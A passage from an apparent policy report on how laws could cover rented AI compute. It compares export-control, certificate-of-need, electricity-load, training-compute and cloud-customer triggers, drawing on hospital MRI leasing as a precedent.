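The rule is in force, but its legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress to regulate remote access. A data-center operator could cite that support and the earlier advice on computing services to argue that BIS has exceeded its powers.

BIS has a good reply when someone ships chips to a data center knowing who will use them, because export controls have long applied to the intended use of goods. Its position is weaker when the chips are already abroad and a foreign operator accepts a new customer, because BIS would have to treat that change of use as a transfer of the chips. Morrison Foerster also considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

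The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would settle much of the argument over whether export controls cover remote access by adding remote access alongside exports throughout the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The government would no longer need to show that anyone had shipped or transferred a chip. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

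The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, and the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. It had not become law as of December 2026. Several lawmakers want to attach it and other chip measures to the annual defense bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

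BIS is accepting comments on its rule until January 19, 2027, and could still change it. Data centers already providing more than the threshold amount to restricted companies have until about February 17, 90 days from the effective date, to get a license.

### American developers with clusters abroad

None of these measures would require OpenAI or Anthropic to obtain approval for a foreign cluster on the basis of its cost. The new data-center provision depends on a customer's ties to China or another listed country, and the Remote Access Security Act covers access by foreign persons. An American developer could rent 100,000 chips in Norway without triggering either, although the chips' exporter might need a license under other rules.

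A national review law could borrow the export rule's test of where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The United States could then require an American developer to apply before taking control of a large cluster anywhere, including through a foreign subsidiary. The regulator could fine a parent company that failed to apply, or restrict its business at home.

The regulator would have trouble checking what the developer reported. American inspectors could enter a Norwegian data center only with Norway's consent, and the provider might have no legal duty to answer their questions. The host government could help by collecting its own information. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Those reports could reveal a large cluster, but not necessarily which developer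 was using it.

A developer could also move its headquarters abroad. That would be a drastic way to avoid a review lasting a few weeks, and the developer would still be subject to American export controls if it needed American chips, because those controls continue to apply when the chips move between countries. Capital-expenditure review would not similarly reach a developer that had left and rented its compute from a foreign company.

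## How health-care buyers responded to gaps in review

Certificate-of-need laws affected what health-care providers bought and where they put it more clearly than how much they spent. This is what one would expect if buyers shifted toward whatever the laws did not cover, but the studies rarely contain evidence of buyers' reasons.

The closest parallel to rented compute comes from North Carolina. Small hospitals that could not justify their own MRI scanner under the state's plan rented days on a vendor's mobile scanner. Most of the vendors' scanners either had a certificate or were exempt because they predated the rule, so the vendor had often gone through review instead of the hospital.

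### Total spending and its form

In *The impact of certificate of need controls on hospital investment*, Salkever and Bice (1976) found that the early state laws did not reduce total hospital investment. Hospitals added beds more slowly but spent more on new services and equipment.

Salkever and Bice suggested two reasons why hospitals put their money into equipment instead of beds. The laws and the agencies applying them concentrated on beds, and hospitals were under financial and organizational pressure to expand. Neither reason requires a plan to evade the law. A hospital denied approval for 50 beds still has money to invest and doctors who want new machines.

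Salkever and Bice warned against treating their results as support for broader and stricter review, because regulators would struggle to review many small projects. An AI law with a low threshold for compute contracts would have the same problem.

Some hospitals also invested more before the laws took effect because they expected review, according to a 1976 study by Hellinger. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against these laws, summarizes the study in its *Appendix of Certificate of Need (CON) Studies*. The finding complicates comparisons of spending before and after a law, since part of any later drop may be due to hospitals having invested early.

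The evidence on beds is more consistent. *The effect of certificate-of-need laws on hospital beds and healthcare expenditures* (Hellinger 2009) estimates, from state data for 1985, 1990, 1995 and 2000, that the laws reduced the number of beds by about 10 percent and health spending by almost 2 percent. Other differences between the states could explain part of both results.

*What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a review funded by the Kentucky Hospital Association, concludes that most studies find fewer beds under these laws. One study followed the same Tennessee hospitals from 1980 to 1984 and still found a reduction, which suggests that the laws restrained existing hospitals as well as new ones. But a study of repeals in several states found no evidence that beds per person rose afterward.

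*Certificate of need laws* (Conover and Bailey, 2020) is the widest survey of the evidence on total spending, a systematic review of 90 works whose search ended in 2010. It judged that the evidence best fitted no change in overall health spending. One study it relied on found that Medicare spending was 1.8 percent lower in states with strict laws, while total health spending did not change measurably. To reconcile the two results, Conover and Bailey assumed that spending rose elsewhere in the health system. That would be a large shift in who paid, but they did not observe it.

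They also estimated that the laws' costs to society in 2008 exceeded their benefits by $302 million, or 8 percent. Their 90 percent interval is very wide, running from costs of about a quarter of the benefits to more than three times the benefits.

### Offices, clinics and neighboring states

Early review laws applied mainly to hospitals and similar institutions, so a physician could often install a CT scanner in a private office without approval. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that then advised Congress, discussed this gap in its 1978 report *Policy Implications of the Computed Tomography (CT) Scanner*. Congress partly closed the gap in 1979 by amending the federal planning act to make state programs review expensive equipment outside a health-care facility if it would serve hospital inpatients. A physician could still install an office scanner without review if it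 served only outpatients.

MRI scanners spread during the 1980s, when hospitals had a reason besides avoiding review to move scanning elsewhere. In 1983, Medicare began paying hospitals a flat amount for each inpatient stay, based on the diagnosis, so extra scans during the stay no longer brought in extra money. A count of scanners in physicians' offices therefore can't show how many were put there to avoid review.

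Where states extended review beyond hospitals, it seems to have restricted entry. Stratmann and colleagues (2024), whose work Courtemanche and Garuccio consider particularly rigorous, studied ambulatory surgery centers from 1991 to 2019. These centers are usually owned by physicians and perform operations that don't need a hospital stay, and a law that covered only hospitals would have left them free to open. Six states stopped requiring certificates for the centers during that period, which raised the number of centers per person by more than 40 percent overall and by more than 90 percent in rural areas.

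Imaging laws also affect which providers perform scans. Stratmann and Baker (2017), in *Barriers to Entry in the Healthcare Markets*, examined laws in 21 states that restrict purchases of MRI, CT or PET scanners, using a difference-in-differences design, which removes fixed differences between the groups it compares. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, Baker and Stratmann found in the 2021 journal version that fewer new MRI providers entered the market in states with these laws. Courtemanche and Garuccio also cite the study as evidence of more scans per hospital. Established hospitals therefore gained at the expense of newer hospitals and providers outside hospitals. Baker and Stratmann also found that patients left the state for scans more often under these laws.

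Scanner locations near state borders fit that result. Horwitz and Polsky (2015), also covered in Courtemanche and Garuccio's review, compared counties on either side of a border where only one state required a certificate for MRI. Counties without the requirement had 6.4 more MRI scanners per million people. The difference was larger where no major river separated the counties, which suggests that providers placed scanners where patients from the regulated side could reach them.

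A border comparison can't fully separate the effect of the certificate law from that of other state policies that change at the same border. Horwitz and colleagues (2024) partly addressed this by comparing MRI with CT. Neighborhoods in a regulated state were 14 percent less likely to have an MRI provider than those across the border in an unregulated state, but they found no similar difference for CT. They also found that the laws reduced scans of low medical value, the kind of waste that review was meant to prevent, and had a negligible effect on high-value scans.

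### Mobile scanners in North Carolina

Under North Carolina's plan, a rural hospital that leased a mobile MRI scanner could apply to buy a fixed one only if it performed more than 1,716 scans a year. A hospital below that level could keep leasing or ask the state for an exception.

A July petition from Cape Fear Valley Health System (2016), which ran several hospitals in the state, lists 71 rural hospitals and their MRI volumes. Fifteen relied on mobile scanners, and only one of the fifteen performed more than 1,716 scans. Nine rented from a single vendor, Alliance.

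The petition argued that the rule held such hospitals "hostage to a vendor contract". Cape Fear's hospital in Bladen County paid nearly $170,000 a year to rent a mobile scanner one day a week. The hospital performed 331 scans in the 2015 federal fiscal year, so it paid about $514 in rent per scan.

A new fixed scanner cost $1 million to $1.5 million. Cape Fear's calculation used $2 million, including building work, and spread it over seven years. With staff and repairs, owning a scanner would cost about $461,000 in the second year. The table compares that with renting, assuming each extra day costs the same as the first.

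| Use of the scanner | Yearly cost of renting | Yearly cost of owning |
|---|---|---|
| One day a week | $170,000 | $461,000 |
| Two days a week | $340,000 | $461,000 |
| Three days a week | $510,000 | $461,000 |

So the complaint was reasonable for a hospital that needed a scanner most of the week, but not for one that needed it only on Mondays. Cape Fear put the break-even point at 400 scans a year, which looks too low. It counted both the revenue from all 400 scans and the $170,000 saved on the mobile scanner as gains from the purchase, but it would have earned much of that revenue with the mobile scanner anyway.

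A hospital that needed a scanner only one day a week would probably have rented one even without a certificate law, so its renting is weak evidence of avoidance. The law changed behavior only for hospitals that would otherwise have bought scanners. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that Perry (2017) found evidence of such hospitals, which relied on mobile scanners under the restrictions and stopped once the state let them buy.

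Travis and Restrepo report in *Committee Rejects Proposal To Reduce MRI Acquisition Costs* that a state committee had unanimously rejected an earlier Cape Fear petition. One member, Trey Adams, called the rule "a chicken and an egg situation" because a hospital with a part-time scanner could hardly reach the volume needed to justify a full-time one. Others answered that the special exception already covered such cases.

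At least one county overcame the problem. NCDHHS's *MRI by MRI Service Areas* (2009), a draft table from the state health department, lists 1,667 mobile scans for the hospital in Edgecombe County. The department weighted some types of scan more heavily, which raised the total to 2,037. The 2009 plan provided for one fixed scanner in the county, and the hospital had one by 2015.

The same table shows how the state treated the rented machines. Most entries for mobile scanners have either a certificate number or the word "Grandfathered", which marks scanners exempt because they were in use before the rule, but some entries have neither.

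| Site in the 2009 table | Mobile scans | Status of the scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Bladen County Hospital | 441 | Certificate |
| Chatham Hospital | 443 | Exempt |
| Ashe Memorial Hospital | 1,046 | Exempt for 776 scans, certificate for 270 |
| Duplin General Hospital | 1,189 | Exempt |
| Carolina Orthopaedic Specialists, Caldwell County | 1,381 | Exempt |
| Heritage Hospital, Edgecombe County | 1,667 | Certificate for 856 scans, exempt for 811 |

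Courtemanche and Garuccio call the mobile scanners in Perry's study "unregulated", but that is misleading for many of them. A vendor with a certificate had already gone through review, and a hospital could then buy days of scanning from it without justifying a scanner of its own. One certificate number appears beside five sites in five counties. The state had approved the equipment, but each of the five users got access without a separate finding that it needed a scanner.

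The Hope clinic's position was different because its provider planned to bring in new machines that had neither a certificate nor an exemption.

Exempt scanners were a larger gap. The orthopedic practice in Caldwell County performed more scans than most of the rural hospitals that relied on mobile units, using equipment that had never needed approval. One of Alliance's exempt scanners was listed as a fixed unit at a hospital in Durham, where it performed 3,856 scans. By renting, the hospital got the use of a busy scanner without either company undergoing review.

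### What the studies cannot show

Nobody knows how often health-care buyers shaped a deal to avoid review. Courtemanche and Garuccio group the research by 16 outcomes, such as beds, prices and surgeries, and leasing is not among them. A buyer that keeps a deal outside the law's scope files no application, so the agency's records leave out the deals that avoided review.

A study of avoidance would need contracts on both sides of a threshold or a rule change, with enough detail to separate purchases from leases and services. An unusual number of projects costing just under the threshold, for example, would suggest that buyers were adjusting them. The court cases describe a few deals of this kind, including the Southern MRI dispute, but cases reach court because somebody objected, so they can't be used to estimate how common such deals are.

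Even the effects that researchers have measured are uncertain. Many studies compare states that have these laws with states that don't. Better studies track what happens after a law changes, but often in only one state. Courtemanche and Garuccio warn that older studies of this kind may overstate their statistical confidence. When several states change their laws at different times, the usual methods can give biased results if the effects differ between states. Researchers published most of the work before they understood this problem.

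The evidence on the total number of MRI scanners is especially unclear. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite the same 2003 study by Conover and Sloan as finding both that repeal increased the number of scanners per person and that it had no lasting effect on the spread of several technologies, including MRI. Both could be true if the increase was temporary, but Courtemanche and Garuccio do not explain the difference.

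### From scanners to clusters

AI developers would have at least as strong a reason to avoid review as hospitals did, because equipment is expensive and delay could cost more. A study of 262 Kentucky applications from January 2019 to May 2023, which Courtemanche and Garuccio cite, found that regulators took an average of 5.4 months to decide unopposed applications and 10.2 months to decide opposed ones. The hypothetical 145-day training run would take less than five months. Opposed applications may have been harder cases anyway, so competitors did not necessarily cause all of the extra delay.

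An active rental market also makes avoidance easier, as it did for rural hospitals. But OpenAI and Anthropic already rent nearly all their compute without a review law, so if they kept renting after one passed, that would not show that they were avoiding it. Shorter leases, contracts that no longer assigned particular machines, or more sites outside the jurisdiction would be better evidence.

The hospitals' rentals differ from most frontier AI compute contracts. A mobile scanner spends Monday at one hospital and Tuesday at another, so each hospital has it part-time, much like a customer with reserved capacity in a shared cluster. A developer with a five-year lease on a dedicated cluster is more like the Durham hospital, which had a scanner full-time.

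The health-care record probably overstates how easily large AI clusters would escape review altogether. Physicians' offices are numerous and a scanner fits in a trailer, while frontier-scale compute has few sellers and their sites are visible. But North Carolina's vendors had approval for their scanners while their customers changed from day to day, and an AI law that copied this arrangement would leave the developer using the compute unexamined.

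Few sellers could also mean higher prices. When North Carolina proposed to let more rural hospitals buy scanners, Alliance objected that the hospitals would take on too much fixed cost and might leave the machines underused. These concerns were fair, but Alliance also stood to lose customers. A cloud company with approved clusters would similarly benefit if developers struggled to get their own approved, and it might lobby to keep the rules strict.

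Review might affect where developers put their compute more than it affected where health-care providers put their scanners. Scanners clustered on the unregulated side of state borders, and patients crossed for scans even though each had to make the trip. A developer only has to send data, and Chinese companies' chip rentals abroad suggest that developers will do so when the rules at home are strict enough. Finding a distant site with enough power is harder than moving a scanner across a county line, but a developer planning a new cluster has to look for such a site anyway.

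Exemptions for existing equipment could matter for longer than legislators expect. North Carolina's exemption covers mobile equipment in use before March 1993, and Cape Fear's petition still listed a "grandfathered" Alliance scanner at Dosher Memorial Hospital in 2015. According to the petition, a scanner lasts about seven years, so the exemption had probably passed to replacement machines. If an AI law worked the same way, the owner of an exempt cluster could, without review, replace its chips with much faster ones and rent them to a frontier developer. A legislature could prevent this by limiting the exemption to the original chips or to the cluster's original computing power. Developers and providers would still have a reason to buy as much as possible before the law took effect, as hospitals did in Hellinger's 1976 study.

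## Laws triggered by electrical load, training compute or cloud customers

Laws triggered by capital expenditure are hard to apply to rented compute because they depend on a purchase. Other laws are triggered by a building's electricity use, a developer's training of a model, or a provider's dealings with a customer. A rented chip draws as much power and performs as many operations as an owned one, and these laws apply regardless of who owns the hardware, so they avoid most of the dispute over leases and services.

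These laws usually demand less than capital-expenditure review does. They can impose three kinds of duty:

- A permission duty bars a company from going ahead until a regulator approves.
- A reporting duty makes a company give information to a regulator or the public.
- A conduct duty makes a company take a precaution or pay a cost, without waiting for approval.

Certificate-of-need laws require regulated parties to get permission. The European Union's AI Act and California's frontier AI law impose reporting and conduct duties but do not require approval before a training run. Electricity rules come closer to requiring permission, because a large data center usually needs permits and a grid connection.

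### Thresholds in megawatts

American rules for large electricity users start at very different loads. The new federal act starts at 20 megawatts and New York's pause at 50. Utah's 2025 law on large loads starts at 100, according to Hiatt's *Data Center Growth*, a presentation to the state's legislature. Florida also uses 100 megawatts in a tax definition. The Utah Legislature's *Data Center Definition (proposed)* would create one category from 10 to just under 100 megawatts and another from 100 upward. The proposal defines a data center as a facility used primarily "to house computing equipment", so a landlord's building full of a tenant's chips would qualify.

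The table converts the electrical-load thresholds into numbers of H100 chips, assuming that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling. It also shows how long that many chips would take to reach the training thresholds in EU and California law, at the 4×10^14 FLOP per second per chip assumed in earlier examples.

| Site load | H100s it could power | Time to 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Time to 10^26 FLOP (California) |
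|---|---|---|---|
| 20 megawatts | About 14,000 | 20 days | 203 days |
| 50 megawatts | About 36,000 | 8 days | 81 days |
| 100 megawatts | About 71,000 | 4 days | 41 days |

A site just below Utah's electrical-load threshold could train a model covered by California's frontier AI law in about six weeks. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so training times will shorten unless legislators lower the load thresholds.

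### New York's pause

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed Executive Order 62, which suspends some state permits for data centers that use 50 megawatts or more. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the Department of Environmental Conservation must hold certain discretionary applications to build or expand a covered data center that it had not found complete before the order. The hold lasts until another department finishes a statewide study of data centers' effects on energy, water, air, noise and disadvantaged communities.

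Local governments can still issue permits, and the order does not prohibit data-center development, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review* (2026). News reports made the order sound broader. CBS News' *New York enacts nation's first statewide moratorium on data centers* described a one-year pause in construction. The law firm Phillips Lytle (2026) found the one-year limit in the governor's press release but no deadline for the study in the order itself.

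The pause is the closest of these electricity rules to certificate of need, because the state can keep a builder from starting regardless of how the builder is financed. The pause would apply to Lake Mariner, the New York site where Fluidstack supplies Anthropic, if its owner wanted an expansion that needed one of the suspended permits. If Google took over Fluidstack's lease and trained its own models in the existing buildings, nobody would need a new construction permit.

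A broader bill, A11560, passed the legislature in June. DLA Piper reports that the bill defines a data center as a facility with a peak demand of at least 1 megawatt, imposes renewable-energy and labor duties at 5 megawatts and above, and classifies sites of 20 megawatts or more as large. Its key restrictions would not apply to projects already under construction when it takes effect, although Facilities Dive reports that other requirements would affect existing data centers. Hochul had not acted on the bill by November 23 and has until the end of the year to do so, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

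Hochul announced a separate office for AI developers on the same day as the pause. The office will begin to implement the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, and give developers a way to report serious safety incidents, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026). The environmental department reviews the data centers themselves. Unless the two agencies share information, the department could approve a site without knowing which developer will train models there, and the AI office could receive an incident report without knowing which site the developer used.

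### The federal act of December 2026

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act imposes a conduct duty by requiring new data centers to have plans either to pay for the extra electricity demand they create or to build their own power supply. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 (TechRadar, *Is it a perfect bill?*, 2026), the House followed on December 1 by 249 to 176 (Gibbs, *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers*, 2026), and President Trump signed it on December 3 (Neenan, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, 2026).

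Much of the act aims to speed up construction by shortening environmental reviews and limiting lawsuits. It does not give a federal regulator power to decide whether a data center should exist.

Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) analyzes the bill as its sponsors released it in September. That version covers demand of 20 megawatts or more from data centers, including those used for AI training, cloud computing and cryptocurrency. A utility must calculate all the costs it incurs only because the data center connected, such as new generation and power lines, and may not pass any of them to other customers. It must also require financial assurances before it builds, and the data center keeps paying if it ends its contract early.

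Several parts of the September text address problems that an outlay law would also face:

- **Division among sites.** The 20 megawatts can come from several sites "under common ownership or control".
- **Construction in phases.** A project counts from the start if its builder can reasonably expect it to reach 20 megawatts when complete.
- **Intermediaries.** A separate rule on transmission prices applies whether the data center buys the service directly or another entity buys it on the data center's behalf.

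The meaning of "control" could matter for a developer that leases several small buildings from different landlords. A regulator could add the buildings together if exclusive use amounts to control, but each landlord's building would count separately if control means the power to sell or manage the property.

The transmission rule covers only sites connected to the bulk-power system, so a campus that generated all its own power could stay outside it. A data center might do this regardless of the rule, to avoid waiting for a new connection. Gibbs reports that these waits are commonly four to seven years where the grid has little spare capacity.

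The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, had planned uniform rules for connecting loads of 20 megawatts or more, according to Nixon Peabody's *Data center site selection strategy update* (2026). In June it instead ordered six regional grid operators to defend or change their own rules. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) reports that the operators' proposals differ on costs, when a site must cut its power use, and whether it must provide its own power supply. FERC left decisions about where to build with the states.

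### The tenant behind the meter

A rule tied to a site treats leased and owned clusters alike, but metered load does not show who the tenant is or what the tenant uses the cluster for. A 140-megawatt cluster serving a chatbot may look much like one training the next model. Even the federal act, which mentions AI training, puts it in the same category as data hosting.

The reporting duties in these laws also mostly concern resources. California enacted seven data-center laws in September 2026. One of them, AB 1577, requires operators to report their electrical capacity, energy and water use, cooling efficiency, on-site generation and similar information, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Enacts Comprehensive Regulatory Framework For Data Centers* (2026). A state planner could use these figures to forecast electricity demand, but they would not show an AI regulator which developer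 was using the site or how much computation its next model needed.

A tenant may still pay for a duty that falls on its landlord. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) expects that landlords may try to pass higher grid costs on to tenants. That may be enough for a law about electricity bills, since the customer causing the cost then pays it. A safety duty is harder to pass on, because a landlord cannot test a model it has no access to.

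The best argument for a load trigger is that it gives early warning, because a builder has to arrange power long before it installs chips. Gibbs cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures showing 32.2 gigawatts of proposed data-center capacity in Pennsylvania and 1.5 gigawatts in operation. A regulator could use such proposals to decide which owners to ask about future tenants, though many of the projects may never go ahead.

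### How the EU and California count training compute

A training-compute threshold puts the duty on the company that develops the model. Under the EU's AI Act (2024), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. It does not need approval before training.

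The Act defines a provider as a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. Because the definition includes having a model developed, a developer that pays a cloud company to carry out the whole training run and deliver the finished model is still the provider, although it might have acquired no equipment under North Carolina's wording.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The law covers developers once they start training a model that they intend to take past that amount. Frontier developers must publish information about a new model by the time they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state. The largest must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

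Both laws count more than the main training run, but they do not count quite the same things.

| Computation | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counts | Counts |
| Later fine-tuning by the same developer | Counts if it improves the model before release | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts on the same condition | Counts |
| Generating artificial training data | Counts, according to the Act's recitals | Not mentioned |

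Suppose a developer uses 8×10^25 FLOP for the main run, 1.5×10^25 for reinforcement learning, and 10^25 to generate training data with an older model. The total under EU rules is 1.05×10^26. If California leaves out the compute used to generate data, its total is 9.5×10^25, just below the state's threshold. A California regulator could argue that generating the data was part of the training, but the developer could reasonably cite the statute's list in reply.

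Neither count depends on where the chips were or how the developer paid for them. The five contracts for 20,000 chips each, which would escape a $1 billion equipment threshold that had no aggregation rule, each add 10^26 FLOP to the same total. A slow run on one cluster also counts in full. Distributed training makes the total harder to check but does not reduce it.

The European trigger has a gap for models that a developer uses only internally, because the Act mainly regulates models placed on the EU market. California's law covers some internal use by requiring the largest developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

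### SB 1047 and the price of a training run

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would initially have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have calculated that cost from the average market price of cloud compute when training began, whether they owned or rented the hardware.

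For a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s, the calculation is:

10^26 FLOP ÷ (4×10^14 FLOP per second × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 69.4 million chip-hours

69.4 million chip-hours × $2.50 ≈ $174 million

The method would assign the same $174 million value to a developer that bought 100,000 chips for $4 billion, one that rented them, and one that rented 20,000 chips and trained for five times as long. It would count an hour's rental of the 100,000-chip cluster at its $250,000 price, rather than at the cluster's full value as full-value deeming would, but would still cover a large run that lasts only a few months.

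The bill would also have required developers, before training began, to protect the model against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. These were conduct duties, and the developer could have started training without a certificate.

"Average market price" is open to dispute because cloud prices vary. At the $1.49 to $3.90 per chip-hour quoted earlier, the same run costs between $103 million and $271 million. The bill would have let the developer reasonably assess the cost itself, so a developer close to the threshold would have had good reason to base its average on cheap providers.

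Falling prices would have caused a larger problem over time. At $1.44 per H100-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs almost exactly $100 million. Below that price, a model just over the compute threshold would have failed the cost test and fallen outside the bill. A legislature could fix this by dropping the cost test or lowering the dollar amount as prices fall. It could also keep the exemption if it wanted to regulate only developers that spend a great deal.

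Newsom argued in his veto message for SB 1047 that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous. That objection applies to every trigger based on size, including capital-expenditure review. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, still uses a compute threshold, but it requires more transparency and fewer precautions than SB 1047 would have.

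### Revenue tests

Newer laws also apply according to the developer's size. SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on frontier developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act, as passed by legislators in 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, but later amendments replaced that test with $500 million in revenue.

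A company cannot reduce its revenue by renting chips instead of buying them, and its accounts already record that revenue. Counting affiliates' revenue also prevents it from avoiding a revenue threshold by training in a subsidiary that has no sales. But revenue is a better measure of a company's ability to comply than of the danger it poses. A new company could raise several billion dollars, rent a large cluster and train a frontier model before it sold anything. SB 53 would still impose its lighter duties on that company, because those depend on compute alone, but a law that used revenue for every duty would not cover it.

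### Checking training compute in advance

The usual criticism of training-compute thresholds is that a regulator cannot verify a model's total training compute before the run. Inspecting the cluster shows which chips it has, but the developer may still stop early, extend a promising run, or add reinforcement learning months later.

The AI Act's drafters replied that developers plan large runs carefully and allocate compute in advance, so they know whether they will cross the threshold. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept estimates accurate to within 30 percent, based on either the hardware and its running time or the model's size and training data. A developer can therefore give a useful estimate, but that does not mean a regulator can trust it.

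Contracts provide a partial check. If a developer has access to 100,000 H100s for 145 days, their rated peak speed sets a ceiling:

100,000 chips × 9.9×10^14 FLOP per second × 12.5 million seconds ≈ 1.2×10^27 FLOP

The run in the earlier example uses 5×10^26, about 40 percent of that ceiling. A regulator can be confident that a developer with a tenth of these chips for a month cannot reach 10^26 on them alone. But if a developer has all of them, the regulator cannot tell from the contract whether it will do one large run or fifty small ones.

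Better training methods gradually make a fixed compute threshold less effective, because developers need less compute to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a wide uncertainty range of roughly five to fourteen months. If the central estimate still holds, a developer could match today's 10^26-FLOP model with about 3.5×10^25 FLOP after one year and 1.25×10^25 after two. Both later models would fall below California's threshold.

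The largest training runs also keep growing, so a fixed threshold begins to cover models that are no longer near the frontier. Epoch AI had identified more than thirty models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. The statutory threshold can therefore miss models with dangerous abilities that were trained with less compute, while covering developers who are not among the leaders.

Both laws provide for updates. The European Commission can change the threshold without new EU legislation, and it can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes each year, but legislators have to adopt them. Updating works for a reporting duty because the main loss from a late update is information. If a law instead required approval before training, a developer could train without it while the old threshold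 was still in force.

### What a cloud provider knows

A third approach puts the duty on the company selling the compute. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed adapting the rules that make banks identify their customers. Cloud companies would identify customers that wanted enough compute for frontier training, keep records and report to the government. In some cases, the government could tell a provider to refuse a customer. Egan and Heim wanted to close the gap that let foreign companies rent chips they could not legally import, and they favored a high compute threshold so that ordinary cloud customers would not notice the system.

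In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) developed the idea further by describing four jobs a provider could do: secure the models and hardware, keep records, verify what customers report, and help enforce the rules. A provider is well placed for some of these jobs because it already collects information to run its business and bill customers.

- From the contract, it knows who pays, how many chips the customer reserves, how they connect and for how long.
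- From operating the cluster, it can often measure power draw, how busy the chips are and how much data moves between them.
- It usually cannot see the training data, the code or the abilities the developer wants the model to have unless it looks inside the customer's work.

A cloud provider can sometimes tell whether a customer is training a model or serving users without reading the customer's data. An ordinary training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and produces regular bursts of network traffic as they exchange updates, whereas the load from serving users rises and falls during the day. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish because much of the hardware is generating answers, as it would for users. If a developer controls the software on a dedicated cluster, the provider may also be able to measure little beyond electricity use and network traffic.

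SB 1047 also contained a version of this duty. Operators of clusters with a peak of at least 10^20 operations per second would have had to identify customers that used enough compute to train a covered model, ask about their purpose, and be able to shut down their work. An H100 performs up to 9.9×10^14 operations per second, so a cluster would need about 101,000 of them to qualify, and the 100,000-chip cluster used in these examples would have fallen just short. H100s can do simpler 8-bit calculations about twice as fast, and counting those would have halved the number of chips needed, so a threshold in operations per second has to specify the type of operation.

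### The American proposals of 2024

The Commerce Department proposed two rules that would have used customer or cluster information. The first, from January 2024, would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large models capable of aiding malicious cyber activity. OpenAI's rentals from Microsoft would not have triggered a report, because OpenAI is American.

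The second, from September 2024, would have covered American developers and cluster owners directly. It would have required them to report every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months. They would also have had to report when they acquired, developed or came into possession of a cluster above 10^20 operations per second with sufficiently fast connections.

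A developer with a dedicated cloud cluster could have argued that the provider kept possession, the same argument the Hope clinic made in a different setting. But the proposal covered use as well as hardware, so its separate trigger for training runs would still have applied to the developer. This made the argument over possession much less useful.

Both proposals relied at least partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025. The customer rule also relied on an older order about cyberattacks, so the revocation removed only part of its legal basis. No final version of either rule is known. American regulation of cloud customers has since focused on China, most recently through the export rule of November 2026.

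A duty on cloud providers would not cover companies like Google and Meta when they train on their own hardware, because they are then nobody's customer. Few companies own frontier-scale clusters, so regulators could ask them directly. Chains of providers, like the one between Hut 8 and Anthropic, are harder to cover because each company would need to identify its own customer and pass on what it learned.

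Penalties and independent audits would discourage providers from accepting a large customer's claims without checking them. Asking for facts that the provider needs for billing, such as the number of chips and the dates, would also discourage this, because false answers would be easier to detect.

### Five deals under each trigger

The comparison below assumes a California developer that trains one model with 5×10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s over 145 days. The developer has more than $500 million in revenue and releases the model in California and the EU. The American sites are new facilities in New York that need the suspended state permits and are used for nothing else. The foreign site is in Norway.

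The outlay law, which has a $1 billion threshold, and the cloud-customer rule are both hypothetical. The cloud-customer rule would require American providers to report any contract that could supply 10^26 FLOP at the chips' peak speed. The table treats SB 1047 as if it had become law. Each cell lists who would have a duty, or which sites would trigger one.

| Trigger and kind of duty | Owned cluster | Five-year lease | Dedicated cloud cluster | Five rentals of 20,000 chips | Foreign rental |
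|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlay, accounting definition only (permission) | Developer | Owner, and probably developer | Provider | Nobody | Nobody |
| Outlay, including leases and comparable arrangements (permission) | Developer | Owner and developer | Provider and developer | Nobody, without an aggregation rule | Nobody |
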